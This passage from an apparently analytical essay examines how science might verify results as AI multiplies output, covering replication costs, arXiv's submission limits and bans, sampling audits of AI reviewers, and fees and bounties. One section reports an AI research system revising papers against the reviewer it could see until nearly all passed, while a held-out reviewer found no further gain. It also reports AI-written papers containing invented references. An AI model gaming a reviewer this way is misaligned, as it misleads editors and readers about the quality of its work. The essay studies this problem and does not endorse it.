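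Cost also limited which claims were tested. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started replications for 198 and finished 164. Tyner and colleagues report that selection depended mainly on what was feasible with limited time and money. The 49 percent therefore describes claims that teams could afford to test, and more expensive research could replicate more or less often.

For 66 of the 164 papers, the teams avoided the cost of collecting data by finding suitable existing data. SCORE paid researchers to do this, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *SCORE replications final call* (2022). The success rate was 51 percent, similar to the 48 percent for newly collected data. AI agents could probably take over much of this work, since Gao and Xiao's agents already rebuild datasets from public and commercial databases. Using existing data is possible only where a survey or government office has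 measured the right things in another year or place.

### When the two results differ

A replication costs far more than a review but does not always settle whether the original claim is correct. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of successful replication, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 29 to 75 percent depending on the definition. The highest figure comes from pooling the new data with the original data, which favors the original claim. Definitions that require the new and original effects to be about the same size give some of the lowest figures.

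The conditions are never quite the same either. In one of the cancer experiments, the team could not obtain all of the original cell lines and proposed others from the same type of tumor. Reviewers approved the plan without raising concerns about the change. After the experiment found no significant effect, reviewers suggested that the different cells might be the reason. Testing that explanation would require another experiment.

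A successful replication leaves questions open too. If both studies used the same faulty questionnaire, both can find the same effect and misinterpret it.

### Predicting which studies will replicate

DARPA started SCORE mainly to find out whether people or machines could predict replication results without doing the experiments. Two teams collected human forecasts, one by having experts discuss each claim in groups before giving an estimate, and the other by having people trade bets on the outcomes. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) puts the accuracy of the two methods at 76 and 78 percent. Always guessing the same answer would be right about half the time.

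None of SCORE's three automated methods was consistently effective. One was a betting market whose traders were all bots. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, told Zimmer that AI was picking up some signal but would have to become much more accurate to be useful by itself. The program began in 2019, so these results are weak evidence of how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

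Even human forecasts are weak substitutes for an experiment. If a forecaster correctly judges 76 percent of the studies that would replicate and 76 percent of those that wouldn't, about three-quarters of the studies she approves will replicate when half of all studies would. If only one in twenty would, that share falls to 14 percent. SCORE's forecasters judged papers from established journals, so their approval may be less reliable for unfiltered AI output.

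Checks that take less work than collecting new data do not reliably predict whether a new study will support a result. In the SCORE program, re-running the original analysis gave at least roughly the published result for 74 percent of the 143 papers tested. But Abatayo and colleagues compared the program's measures and found that passing one kind of check was only weakly related to passing another.

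### A drug candidate that AI proposed

Laboratory tests of AI-proposed findings have the same physical limits. Robin, a system built by the non-profit FutureHouse to generate hypotheses and analyze data, identified a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Blekhman writes that Robin took hours to do the reading, reasoning and data analysis that would normally take a team weeks or months.

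Robin then depended on people to run the experiments, and they changed what it had proposed. According to a reader's comment on Blekhman's essay, Robin had suggested taking cells directly from retinal tissue and feeding them the debris that light-sensing cells shed. The laboratory used a standard cell line and beads instead because they were quicker and easier to get. A good result in this test shows that the drug makes laboratory cells take up more beads, but not that it protects anyone's sight.

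Testing that claim would require studies in animals, which can take many months to breed, and then in patients, who take years to recruit. If Robin needed ten hours to propose the drug and a single animal study took six months, the study would take more than 400 times as long as the proposal and still not show that the drug works in people.

Blekhman explains the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process saves at most the time that part used to take. If reading and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a 40-month project, making them 100 times faster cuts two months to less than a day, but the other 38 months remain.

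The commenter also notes that as AI systems propose more candidates than laboratories can test, the systems' rankings increasingly determine which ones get tested. Laboratories could check a ranking by including two or three low-ranked candidates in each round of tests. If these succeed as often as the top-ranked ones, the ranking is not helping.

### Paperwork and biology

The cancer project recorded how long each phase took, which roughly separates avoidable delays from those that come from the experiment itself.

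| Phase | Average weeks | What the time went on |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 30 | Reading the paper, writing protocols, asking authors for data and materials |
| Review of the plan | 19 | Waiting for referees and revising |
| Preparation | 12 | Getting ready to start |
| Experiments | 90 | Growing cells and animals, taking measurements, repeating failed steps |
| Analysis and writing | 24 | Desk work |
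| Review of the results | 22 | Waiting for referees and revising |

Desk work and review took 95 of the 197 weeks, slightly more than the 90 weeks of laboratory work. If AI did all the design, analysis and writing instantly, it would save 54 weeks and leave 143. If journals also reviewed the papers instantly, 102 weeks would remain, or about two years. Some of the laboratory time was also avoidable, because some steps failed for lack of details that the original papers could have included.

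Replication teams can face other administrative delays before or after these phases. IFP puts the usual wait for a research grant at 8 to 20 months, so a team may wait nearly as long for the money as it later spends on the experiments. Replications can also be hard to publish. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, could not reproduce the results of an AI paper, and a journal rejected her report for lack of novelty.

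Preparation removes some of these delays. Science Exchange had already signed standard contracts with the laboratories in its marketplace, so the cancer project got answers to half of its price requests within two days. Capable, a San Francisco startup, prepared for drug testing in a similar way by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Blekhman reports the company's claim that it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform, drug design, uses AI. The company is hiring engineers to add robotic arms and liquid-handling machines.

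The company's own figure of 24 hours measures how quickly a first result arrives, not how many drugs it can test in a week or what each test costs. Robots mainly increase the number of tests and lower the cost of each. Suppose a technician can prepare 100 cell samples a day, and each sample has to grow for five days before anyone can measure it. A robot that prepares 1,000 a day lets the laboratory test ten times as many candidates with less labor for each, but the first result still takes five days. The growing time sets a minimum that better software cannot reduce, as does the computing needed to repeat a large training run.

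## Choosing what to check when output exceeds capacity

Robots can run more experiments and agents can re-run more code, but nearly every check still uses some expert hours. Suppose r new results arrive each month, each needs h hours of expert checking, and the experts able to check them have H hours a month to give. The verification backlog, measured in hours of waiting work, then grows each month by:

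backlog growth = r × h − H

A hypothetical field produces 100 results a month that each take 24 hours to check, and its experts can spare 1,500 hours a month. Checking every new result would take 2,400 hours, so the backlog grows by 900 hours a month. After a year, 450 results are waiting, and experts who check them in order need more than seven months to reach a new one. If AI doubles the output, the backlog grows by 3,300 hours a month, nearly four times as fast.

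The formula treats all expert hours as interchangeable, but a geometer cannot check a drug trial. The backlog can therefore grow in one field while experts in another have time to spare.

### Evidence that experts are falling behind

In the survey mentioned earlier, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech questioned 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that 46 percent of the respondents who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time on checking. That is a lot of time, but it doesn't prove that a backlog exists. A scientist who saves eight hours a week and spends three of them checking still has five left. If she uses those five to produce more, r rises, while her checking covers only her own work. The figure is also based on scientists' own estimates of their time.

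*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that takes a problem from a published machine learning paper and tries to beat the paper's method. By its own measurements, it succeeded on 86 of 107 problems, and it wrote a paper on each success. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, nine people reviewed 33 of the 86 papers and rated them on a par with accepted human papers. Only AI systems reviewed the other 53.

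The cost of review does not explain why people read so few of the papers. In an analysis of 33 problems, the system cost an average of about $3,800 per problem. A six-hour review at $100 an hour costs $600, less than a sixth of that. The team may have wanted only a sample, so the 33 papers do not show how many reviews it could have arranged.

The clearest evidence that r has risen comes from Contaldi's study of arXiv. He fitted a growth trend with a seasonal pattern to monthly submission counts and searched for months in which the growth rate changed. He used no software for detecting AI-written text, and he compared the dates with AI model releases only afterwards. Submissions had grown by about 9 percent a year for three decades. Growth outside computer science sped up between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after developers released models that can work for long periods without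 supervision. Since December, papers outside computer science have run 17 percent above their earlier trend. In September 2026 arXiv received a record 40,363 papers.

The increase is largest in fields where researchers can do the whole job at a desk. The table compares submissions from January to September with those from the same months a year earlier and excludes papers also listed under computer science.

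| Field | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6% | 44% |
| Statistics | 15% | 38% |
| Theoretical particle physics | 4% | 22% |
| Astrophysics | 12% | 14% |
| Experimental particle physics | 14% | 11% |

Contaldi cannot tell which papers AI helped to write or whether they are any good. He bases his argument that AI is the cause on the timing and the differences between fields.

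The number of mathematics papers rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. If each paper got two six-hour reviews, the total work would have risen from about 47,000 hours to 98,000. But authors are also the reviewers, and the number of distinct authors rose from 8,267 to 13,536, so the load per author would have risen from 5.7 to 7.3 hours, or 27 percent. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every new author can review as well as the established ones.

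On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. By 23 October, it had still received 14 percent more papers than in all of October 2025.

### Cheap checks before expensive ones

When experts cannot check everything, an editor can put a cheap check first and send on only the papers that pass. The average cost per paper is then:

cost per paper = c1 + q × c2

When a cheap check decides which papers go on to an expensive one, the average cost per paper is c1 + q × c2, where c1 is the cost of the cheap check, c2 is the cost of the expensive one, and q is the share of papers that go on. For example, if a hypothetical $3 AI filter passes 40 percent of papers to a $600 expert review, the average cost is $3 + 0.4 × $600 = $243 per paper, compared with $600 for reviewing everything.

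The formula leaves out the good papers that the filter rejects. Lu and colleagues' automated reviewer has a balanced accuracy of 66 percent on papers from after its training cutoff, about the same as human reviewers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers that it would reject. Suppose the $3 filter passes 66 percent of sound papers and rejects 66 percent of unsound ones, and 200 of 1,000 papers are sound. It passes 404 papers, of which 132 are sound and 272 are unsound, and rejects the other 68 sound papers. The table assumes that the expert review makes no mistakes.

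| Plan for 1,000 papers | Expert hours | Total cost | Sound papers found | Cost per sound paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all of them | 6,000 | $600,000 | 200 | $3,000 |
| Review 404 at random | 2,424 | $242,400 | 81 | $3,000 |
| Filter, then review the 404 that pass | 2,424 | $245,400 | 132 | $1,859 |

The filter makes each expert hour more productive, but it also rejects 68 of the 200 sound papers. A more lenient filter would reject fewer sound papers but save less expert time. Nie and colleagues tuned a filter for mathematics that rejects 58 percent of invalid solutions and at most 5 percent of valid ones. At those rates, a filter would send 526 papers to the experts, who would find 190 sound ones.

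The editor won't notice the 68 lost papers unless someone reads some of the rejected ones. Reviewing a random 40 of the 596 rejected papers would cost $24,000 and turn up about five sound ones. That is too few to measure the loss precisely, but enough to show that the filter is discarding good work.

*MLReplicate* (2026), a test of AI research systems, used a filter without this safeguard. The researchers put 37 AI-written papers through a conference's automated review, where three AI reviewers judged each one. Human experts then wrote three reviews of each of the ten accepted papers. That took 30 human reviews, instead of the 111 needed to cover all 37 papers. The experts were markedly more critical than the AI reviewers, so the filter had let weak papers through. It is unknown how many of the 27 rejected papers were good, because the experts didn't review them.

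A filter also becomes less useful when producers can practise on it. Nam and colleagues' system sends each draft to an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer, runs extra experiments to answer its criticisms, and revises the paper. Nam and colleagues also tested the drafts on a second AI reviewer, whose comments the system never saw. The table shows how many of 49 papers each reviewer accepted.

| AI reviewer | First draft | After one revision | After two revisions |
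|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarPeer, which guided the revisions | 23 | 39 | 46 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which did not | 24 | 36 | 34 |

Both reviewers rated the papers higher after the first revision, so it probably improved them. After the second revision, only the reviewer the system was trying to satisfy rated them higher. An editor who used ScholarPeer as a filter would pass nearly all of these papers, yet ScholarPeer rejected 13 of 38 human-written papers (34 percent) that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025.

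Checks for definite faults are harder to pass through better writing alone. Nam and colleagues ran a set of automated checks on 50 of their system's papers before its agents had repaired any of the faults these checks look for. Re-running the code reproduced the reported scores in all 50, so a filter that did only this would have passed every paper. But in 11 papers the method in the text did not match the code, and 19 of 1,840 references did not exist. The agents later repaired the mismatches and the references, and a repeat of the checks on 49 papers found no faults.

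### Checking a random sample

If nobody can check a whole batch of results, an expert can check a few at random and use them to estimate how many of the rest are unsound. For example, a reviewer might check ten randomly chosen items from the 53 in Gusev and Bernal Neira's corpus, at their assumed three days each, and find all ten sound.

If all ten randomly chosen items pass, the reviewer can rule out 13 unsound items among the 53 at the usual 95 percent confidence level, but not 12. A random ten would miss all the unsound items about 5.7 percent of the time if there were 12, and 4.3 percent of the time if there were 13. The ten checks take 30 working days, or $24,000 at $100 an hour, which is more than the corpus cost to generate at metered rates.

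| Items checked, all sound | Working days | Unsound items that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 12 |
| 20 | 60 | 5 |
| 30 | 90 | 3 |
| 51 | 153 | 0 |

Sampling is much more efficient for large batches, because the number of items to check depends mainly on how low an error rate the reviewer wants to confirm. Expert hours therefore no longer rise with r. If 59 random items all prove sound, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent of the batch is unsound, whether the batch has a thousand items or a million. At three days each, checking 59 items takes 177 working days.

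These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every unsound item. With a perfect reviewer, ten clean results from a large batch rule out error rates above 26 percent. If the reviewer notices only 70 percent of unsound items, the limit rises to 37 percent.

The sample must also be random. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major error in the part of their corpus they have read, but they note that this doesn't establish how much of the rest is sound. Even a random sample can miss a whole subject. Four of the 53 items are potential papers on thermodynamics, and a random sample of ten would miss all four 42 percent of the time. The reviewer could sample each subject separately, but with so few items, that comes close to checking everything.

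Checking a sample of results can show roughly how many of the rest are unsound, but not which ones. If 12 of the 43 unread items are unsound, someone who picks one at random to build on has a 28 percent chance of picking a bad one. A funder can use the batch's error rate to decide whether a system's output deserves more reviewing time, but an engineer who needs one particular bound has to have that bound checked.

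### Auditing AI reviewers

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the claims AI reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. Manufacturers use the same method for goods they produce too fast to inspect one by one. Experts can also decide after each claim whether to continue. If three of the first five claims are unsound, they can stop, because a sample this bad would occur only about 0.1 percent of the time if 5 percent of the accepted claims were unsound.

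Under the proposal, each field would use these error rates to decide how much checking a kind of result needs. Gusev and Bernal Neira distinguish mechanical checks, such as Lean or re-running a computation, from judgment by AI agents and judgment by people. A field would hand a kind of result over to agents only after an audit in that field, run on the model then in use, had found them at least as reliable as human reviewers. If a later audit found them less reliable, people would take the work back. Some software teams already divide review in a similar way, with people reading only the code changes the team considers risky.

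Judgments of importance have no answer key, so the audit would compare them with later outcomes, such as whether other researchers used or replicated the result. Fields would demand more evidence where a mistake would be harmful or hard to reverse. A field could also keep people involved for other reasons, such as keeping control of its direction, but Gusev and Bernal Neira want it to state this openly as a policy.

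The audit has to be quick because models change often. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, on 3 September. Checking 59 whole papers at three days each would keep more than four full-time experts busy for those eight weeks. Checking single claims is more practical. At three hours each, 59 claims would take one expert about 22 working days, though they would cover only one kind of result in one field.

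Showing that agents judge no worse than people takes far more work, because experts have to measure the people's error rate too. To reliably distinguish an error rate of 10 percent from one of 20 percent, the experts would have to check about 200 claims judged by agents and another 200 judged by people. They would also have to be more accurate than the reviewers they were grading, so they would need more time per claim than an ordinary review allows. Adding more AI reviewers can't replace the experts, because similar models make similar errors.

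An audit that samples only accepted claims also misses sound work that the AI reviewers rejected. Experts would have to sample the rejected claims too, just as an editor using a filter would have to sample what it rejects.

### Ranking claims by the value of a check

Staging sorts papers by how good they look, and sampling deliberately ignores the differences between them. Zong and Zhang propose ranking possible checks by how useful each would be for its cost. They score every combination of a claim, a person who could check it, and a depth on their verification ladder:

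priority ∝ (fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × marginal gain) / expected cost

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so only the order of the scores matters.

| Term | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | How competent the person is for the task | Claim and person |
| Uncertainty | How unsettled the evidence is | Claim |
| Value | How much follows if the claim is true or false | Claim |
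| Neglectedness | How little checking the claim has had | Claim |
| Independence | Lower when there are shared laboratories, AI models, code or networks | Claim and person |
| Marginal gain | How much a check of this depth would add | Claim and depth |
| Expected cost | Time, access, computing and what else the person could have done | All three |

Suppose a researcher could either spend 20 hours reproducing a claim that nobody has reproduced or spend one hour writing another summary of it. Both tasks have 0.8 for fit, 0.6 for uncertainty, 0.9 for value, 0.9 for neglectedness and 1 for independence, and these first five terms multiply to 0.389. If the marginal gain is 0.7 for the reproduction and 0.02 for the summary, multiplying by the gain and dividing by the hours gives scores of 0.0136 and 0.0078, so the researcher should do the reproduction. But if the summary's gain is 0.05, its score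 rises to 0.0194 and the researcher should write the summary first.

A small change in one guess can reverse the ranking. The errors also multiply, so if all six terms on the top line are 1.5 times too high, the score is more than 11 times too high. A term of zero removes a task from the list, however important the claim is.

Zong and Zhang call the formula illustrative. They leave pilot projects to estimate each term and test whether highly ranked checks yield more than others for the resources they use. Until someone does this, the formula is mainly a list of things to consider. Value is probably the hardest term to estimate, because authors have a reason to exaggerate it and the consequences of a result may take years to appear.

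A reliable ranking of hypotheses would be very useful when each one takes years to check. Co-Scientist, an AI agent described in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, took two days to suggest five explanations of how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Its top-ranked explanation was the hypothesis that José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working to prove. A laboratory that didn't know their unpublished results could have used the ranking to test that hypothesis first. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how often the top-ranked explanation is right.

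Zong and Zhang also want to increase the number of checks without asking experts for many more hours. Researchers already check a proof before citing it or run a method before comparing it with their own, but they seldom publish what they find. The proposal would have them record each check in a shared database, linked to the exact claim and version. They would enter their own judgment before seeing anyone else's, so that early opinions don't sway later ones. The database would accept papers without promising that an expert would look at them, and it would mark those that no qualified person had checked.

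## Making producers bear the cost of checking

Choosing checks well makes better use of experts' time, but experts still have to do the checking. An author who has an AI system write a paper saves weeks of work, while reviewers, editors and later readers have to spend time finding out whether it is right.

Authors can have little reason to limit what they submit to economics journals. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, reports that only 118 of the 600 highest-ranked economics journals charge a submission fee. The median fee among those is $125, about 1 percent of the estimated value of an acceptance to an author (roughly $12,500). Suppose someone generates a paper for $15 and sends it to a journal that charges nothing, with a 1 percent chance of acceptance. The submission is worth $125 to the author on average. If three reviewers each spend six hours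 on it, their time is worth $1,800 at $100 an hour, which the author has no reason to take into account.

Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, applies the idea to AI across the economy. In their model, more computing makes it cheaper to automate a task but not to verify the output. Companies can safely automate a task when they can afford to verify the output. When they can't, they can still profit by releasing it unchecked, because they keep the savings while others bear much of the harm.

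Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend liability rules that make companies pay for that harm. Liability fits research poorly, because a wrong paper may waste a month in each of twenty laboratories, none of which can prove a loss. Their model is also too pessimistic if AI can greatly reduce the human time a check takes, as it did for the students who reviewed papers with a prepared report in Yue and colleagues' study. But such tools do not solve another problem they raise. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating that work may leave fewer people able to check anything.

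### Recording the argument once

Ma wants authors to do more of the work that makes a paper checkable. He argues that writing a paper no longer takes enough effort to filter out weak work, so the literature is filling with plausible but unreliable papers, which he calls epistemic pollution. Authors would record the structure of their argument once, so that each reader doesn't have to rebuild it from the prose.

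Suppose each reader who checks a paper spends two hours rebuilding structure that the author didn't write down. If 23 readers check it, they spend 46 hours in total. If the author spent five hours writing the structure down and this halved each reader's time, the total would fall to 28 hours. With only three readers, the total would rise from six hours to eight, but the author would spend five of those hours.

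Ma's proposal is a blueprint, a graph that an author publishes alongside the paper. Each point in the graph holds one piece of the argument, and each link shows how two pieces are related, for example that one supports or contradicts the other. Here is an invented example for a paper on training language models:

| Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Method A makes fewer errors than method B |
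| Evidence | On the same test, A gets 12 percent of answers wrong and B gets 15 percent |
| Assumption | The researchers tuned both methods equally hard |
| Synthesis | With equal tuning, the gap in scores comes from the method |
| Risk, added by a reviewer | The logs show 50 settings tried for A and five for B |

Neither the evidence nor the assumption supports the claim alone, so the author joins them in a synthesis entry. A reviewer who doubts the tuning can attach the risk without reconstructing the rest of the paper. The author then has to respond, perhaps by testing 50 settings for B and adding the result, or by no longer marking the claim as supported. Blueprints also have entries for definitions and open questions.

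Ma has built a working prototype. People edit the graph in a browser while AI agents edit the same file through typed commands. About a dozen automatic rules check for structural faults, such as a claim marked as supported with nothing supporting it. The rules only produce warnings, because a structural check cannot determine whether the evidence is good.

Ma presents the saving in reviewers' time as an untested hypothesis. He suggests measuring how long authors take to write blueprints and comparing how many errors reviewers find with and without them. He also warns that journals might demand blueprints from authors without reducing reviewers' work.

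A blueprint is easy to fake, since an AI system can invent a plausible graph as easily as plausible prose. Ma argues that inconsistencies would at least be easier to find, because each commitment is explicit. The author in the example could also leave out the assumption about tuning, and then a reviewer would have to think of it on their own. Ma expects AI agents to write much of each blueprint, which would make authors more willing to adopt them. But a careless author could then produce a blueprint with almost no effort, so its value depends on whether it makes checking faster.

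### Whether better AI reviewers would be enough

Ma gives two reasons why better AI will not solve the problem by itself. First, paper mills and careless authors can keep using unreliable systems, however good the best ones become. Second, a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while someone has to run a better checker on each paper separately.

The opposing view is that AI agents may come to review papers as well as people do, and that anyone can run more reviewing agents as easily as more writing agents. If so, the quality of a paper mill's software would matter little, because its bad papers would fail review. Checking every paper need not be expensive either, since the AAAI conference's AI reviews cost under $1 per paper.

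Human referees may also set a low standard for agents to match. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), an economist describes receiving reports from referees who did not seem to have read the proofs, and suspects that few referees in the field do. The economist tentatively concludes that a reasonably competent person using a leading AI model would probably check the logic of a theory paper better than a typical referee. The person is still needed to decide what to be suspicious of, while the model does the algebra and looks for counterexamples.

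Part of Ma's evidence is now weaker. He cites tests in which AI found few of the errors in papers, but the best AI reviewers in Zubeldia and colleagues' newer study found most of the planted ones. His argument about cost per paper is stronger if cost means expert time. Someone has to judge the complaints in each AI review, and the time this takes will grow with the number of papers until agents are reliable enough that people can act on their verdicts without checking each one. The audits that Gusev and Bernal Neira propose could show when agents have become that reliable for a particular kind of result, but until then producers' behavior still matters.

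### Ways to shift the cost

Journals and archives can use several other instruments, which differ in who ends up paying and in how people can evade them.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who may be shut out | How people can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, logs or formal proofs required at submission | Authors, in preparation time | Authors with confidential data or little technical help | Code that only prints the published numbers; invented logs |
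| Limit on submissions | Prolific authors, by waiting | Careful people who produce a lot | Co-authors take turns submitting |
| Submission fee | Authors or their employers | Authors without grants | Well-funded producers simply pay |
| Refundable deposit | Authors whose papers fail the check | Authors who cannot spare the money | Fixing only what the check looks for |
| Bounty for finding errors | Whoever funds the reward | Papers too obscure to attract checkers | Mass-produced complaints |
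| Ban for careless work | Authors who are caught | Possibly innocent co-authors | Removing the visible signs of carelessness |

Requiring evidence works best when a machine can check it at submission. An author who has run an experiment already has the code, and packaging it may take a few hours. Zhang and colleagues' agents re-ran papers' code for about $2 per paper, so a journal could run each package before review and reject any that fail. This would not catch a wrong method. Formal proofs are stronger evidence, but journals can require them in few fields outside mathematics.

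*Peer Review at Capacity* (2026), an editor's account, recommends checking references, data availability and completeness before a paper reaches a referee. It also proposes letting reviews follow a paper from one journal to the next. If three journals in turn each ask three people to spend six hours on the same paper, the reviews take 54 hours, and reusing the first set could save up to 36. But the transfer requires the author's consent, and authors with bad reviews have the most to gain by refusing.

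### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv had already tightened its rules before it limited submissions. In October 2025 its computer science section began requiring survey articles to pass peer review first, which moved the work of checking them to journals and conferences. Since 21 January 2026, people submitting for the first time have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, as Library Learning Space (2026) reports. Before that, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. The endorsement rule makes it harder to create false identities, but it also shuts out honest newcomers who don't know anyone established in the field.

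The limit of two new papers a month followed on 1 October. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI. Moderators used to step in when someone submitted far more papers than a person could write, but AI has made it unclear how many that is. September's 40,363 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. At ten minutes each, those tickets would take about 1,500 hours, the monthly work of roughly ten full-time people.

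The Insider reports that arXiv's limit on submissions applies in every subject and includes rejected papers, because moderators have spent time on them. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it. A rule from 2024 also prevents anyone from having more than three papers under consideration at once. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small share of authors submit many weak papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Moderators also see thin papers and single studies split into several parts, and a limit gives authors a reason to combine them.

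The limit is severe for an author with many AI-written results. Gusev and Bernal Neira's 45 potential papers would take 23 months to post from one account. But at three days of review per paper, checking two papers would take six working days, so the limit is about what one careful person can manage alongside other work.

The limit is also easy to evade. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. A group of ten could post 20 papers a month, two each. But the limit could delay a supervisor who uploads papers for several students, even if all of them are careful.

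arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4 percent more than in September. Without the limit the number might have been higher, so the record does not prove that it had no effect. But most authors submit far fewer than two papers a month. A limit can stop one person from posting 20 papers, but it does nothing when thousands of people each post one more than they used to.

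### Penalties for careless work

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-written text without checking it. 404 Media quotes Dietterich as saying that with clear proof of this, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Proof includes invented references and remarks the AI model left in the text, such as a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, authors can ask for reinstatement, and in some cases they may submit only work that has already passed peer review.

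The rule allows no second chance, but the chair of the relevant section must confirm each ban and the author can appeal, according to The Next Web. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection program and reader complaints, its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier. Research integrity experts interviewed for Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the policy but doubted that anyone could enforce it at arXiv's scale.

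References are probably the easiest part to enforce. According to a count cited by The Next Web, one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in early 2026. At the 2026 rate, about 146 of arXiv's September submissions would contain one. If section chairs needed 30 minutes to confirm each case, they would spend 73 hours a month in total, spread over many sections.

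The ban therefore gives authors a strong reason to check their references but a much weaker one to check their experiments. For a few dollars, an AI agent can look up every reference and delete leftover remarks, and the paper will then contain no proof of carelessness even if its results are wrong. A ban also matters less to someone who can start again under another name, which is one reason the endorsement rule is useful. Because arXiv holds every author responsible for the whole paper, co-authors who never saw the faulty passage may be banned too.

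### Fees, deposits and bounties

A submission fee discourages authors who expect rejection. An author gains from submitting only if the chance of acceptance is greater than the fee divided by the value of an acceptance. If an acceptance is worth $12,500, the median fee of $125 deters only authors who put their chance below 1 percent. A fee of $1,800, enough to pay three reviewers for six hours each, would deter everyone with a chance below about 14 percent. At a journal that accepts 6 percent of papers, this would include the average author. The fee would also exclude authors with a good paper but no grant, unless the journal waived it.

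Achim suggests fees that depend on a paper's scope, meaning how ambitious or broad it is. In his model, as AI makes it easier for weak researchers to imitate ambitious work, the editor has to ask for ever broader papers to tell strong researchers from weak ones, and broader papers take longer to review. A higher fee for broader papers discourages imitation without adding to the reviewing. In an example with two types of researcher, such fees give the same result as if the editor could see quality, provided that research is easy enough to produce. The result is theoretical, and no journal's experience yet shows whether editors could measure scope well enough to set such fees.

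A refundable deposit can make unsound papers cost their authors more, on average, than sound ones. Suppose authors pay $500 and lose it if reviewers report a serious fault, which they do for 5 percent of sound papers and 50 percent of unsound ones. The expected cost is $25 for a sound paper and $250 for an unsound one, whereas a flat fee would be the same for both. The difference shrinks if reviewers make more mistakes, and a journal that keeps forfeited deposits has an incentive to find fault. Keeping the deposit only for definite faults, such as code that does not produce the reported numbers, would be safer.

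A bounty pays anyone who finds an error. It can attract people with the right expertise whom the editor doesn't know, but AI has made complaints cheap to produce too. Suppose the reward is $200, and an AI agent can write a complaint for $5 that has a 5 percent chance of being right. Each complaint earns its sender an average profit of $5, so people will send as many as they can. A judge who needs 30 minutes per complaint spends an average of ten hours, or $1,000 at $100 an hour, for every real error.

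If the sender had to leave a $20 deposit and lost it when the complaint was wrong, the same complaint would lose $14 on average. A sender who was right 30 percent of the time would still gain an average of $41. The sender would pay for part of the checking, as the author does by leaving a deposit. The reward should come from the author's deposit, because otherwise an author could plant a small error for a friend to find and claim the reward.

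### What a journal's approval is worth

If fees and limits still leave more submissions than reviewers can handle, a journal has to reject some papers unread or let an AI tool screen them. Fourie models how each choice affects the value of the journal's approval. In the model, experts review a randomly chosen quarter of the papers and never make a mistake. The AI tool passes 75 percent of good papers and 20 percent of bad ones. Readers see which papers the journal approved, but not whether an expert or the tool checked them.

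The value of approval is the share of approved papers that are good minus the share of unapproved papers that are good. If 600 of 1,000 papers are good and the journal rejects every paper its experts do not check, it approves 150 papers, all good. Of the 850 rejected papers, 450 (53 percent) are also good, so the value of approval is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47. The table also covers the case where only 200 of the 1,000 papers are good.

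| | 200 good papers | 600 good papers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of approval if the journal rejects unread papers | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Value if the AI tool screens them | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Value if every author can get past the tool | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Rejecting unread papers makes approval more valuable than screening does when fewer than 41 percent of papers are good, and screening makes it more valuable above that. If submissions doubled while the number of reviewers stayed the same, and experts reached only one paper in eight, the 0.47 would fall to 0.43, because even more good papers would go unread.

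The last row of the table shows what happens when authors have the same tool as the journal. They can run it before submitting and fix whatever it would flag. In the model these fixes help a paper pass without making it any better. If only some authors whose papers would fail decide to fix them, the value of approval settles at:

value of approval = display fee + cost of the fix / (1 − share of papers experts review)

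If approval were worth more than the combined cost of the fix and the display fee, which the journal charges for showing its approval, every author with a flagged paper would pay for the fix. If it were worth less, none would. As AI makes the fixes cheaper, the value of approval falls too, however accurate the tool was in trials. Once the fixes are cheap enough, every author makes them and the tool passes every paper. Approval by experts keeps its value because the fixes don't change what experts look for.

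Some fixes do improve a paper. If the tool finds a wrong equation and the author corrects it before submitting, the author has done a check that a referee might otherwise have had to do. The journal learns less from the tool's verdict, but readers get a better paper. Weak papers that get past the tool also lower the value of an expert's approval only when readers don't know how the journal checked each paper. The journal could prevent this by labeling which papers its experts had read and which only the tool had screened, so that readers could judge the two groups separately.
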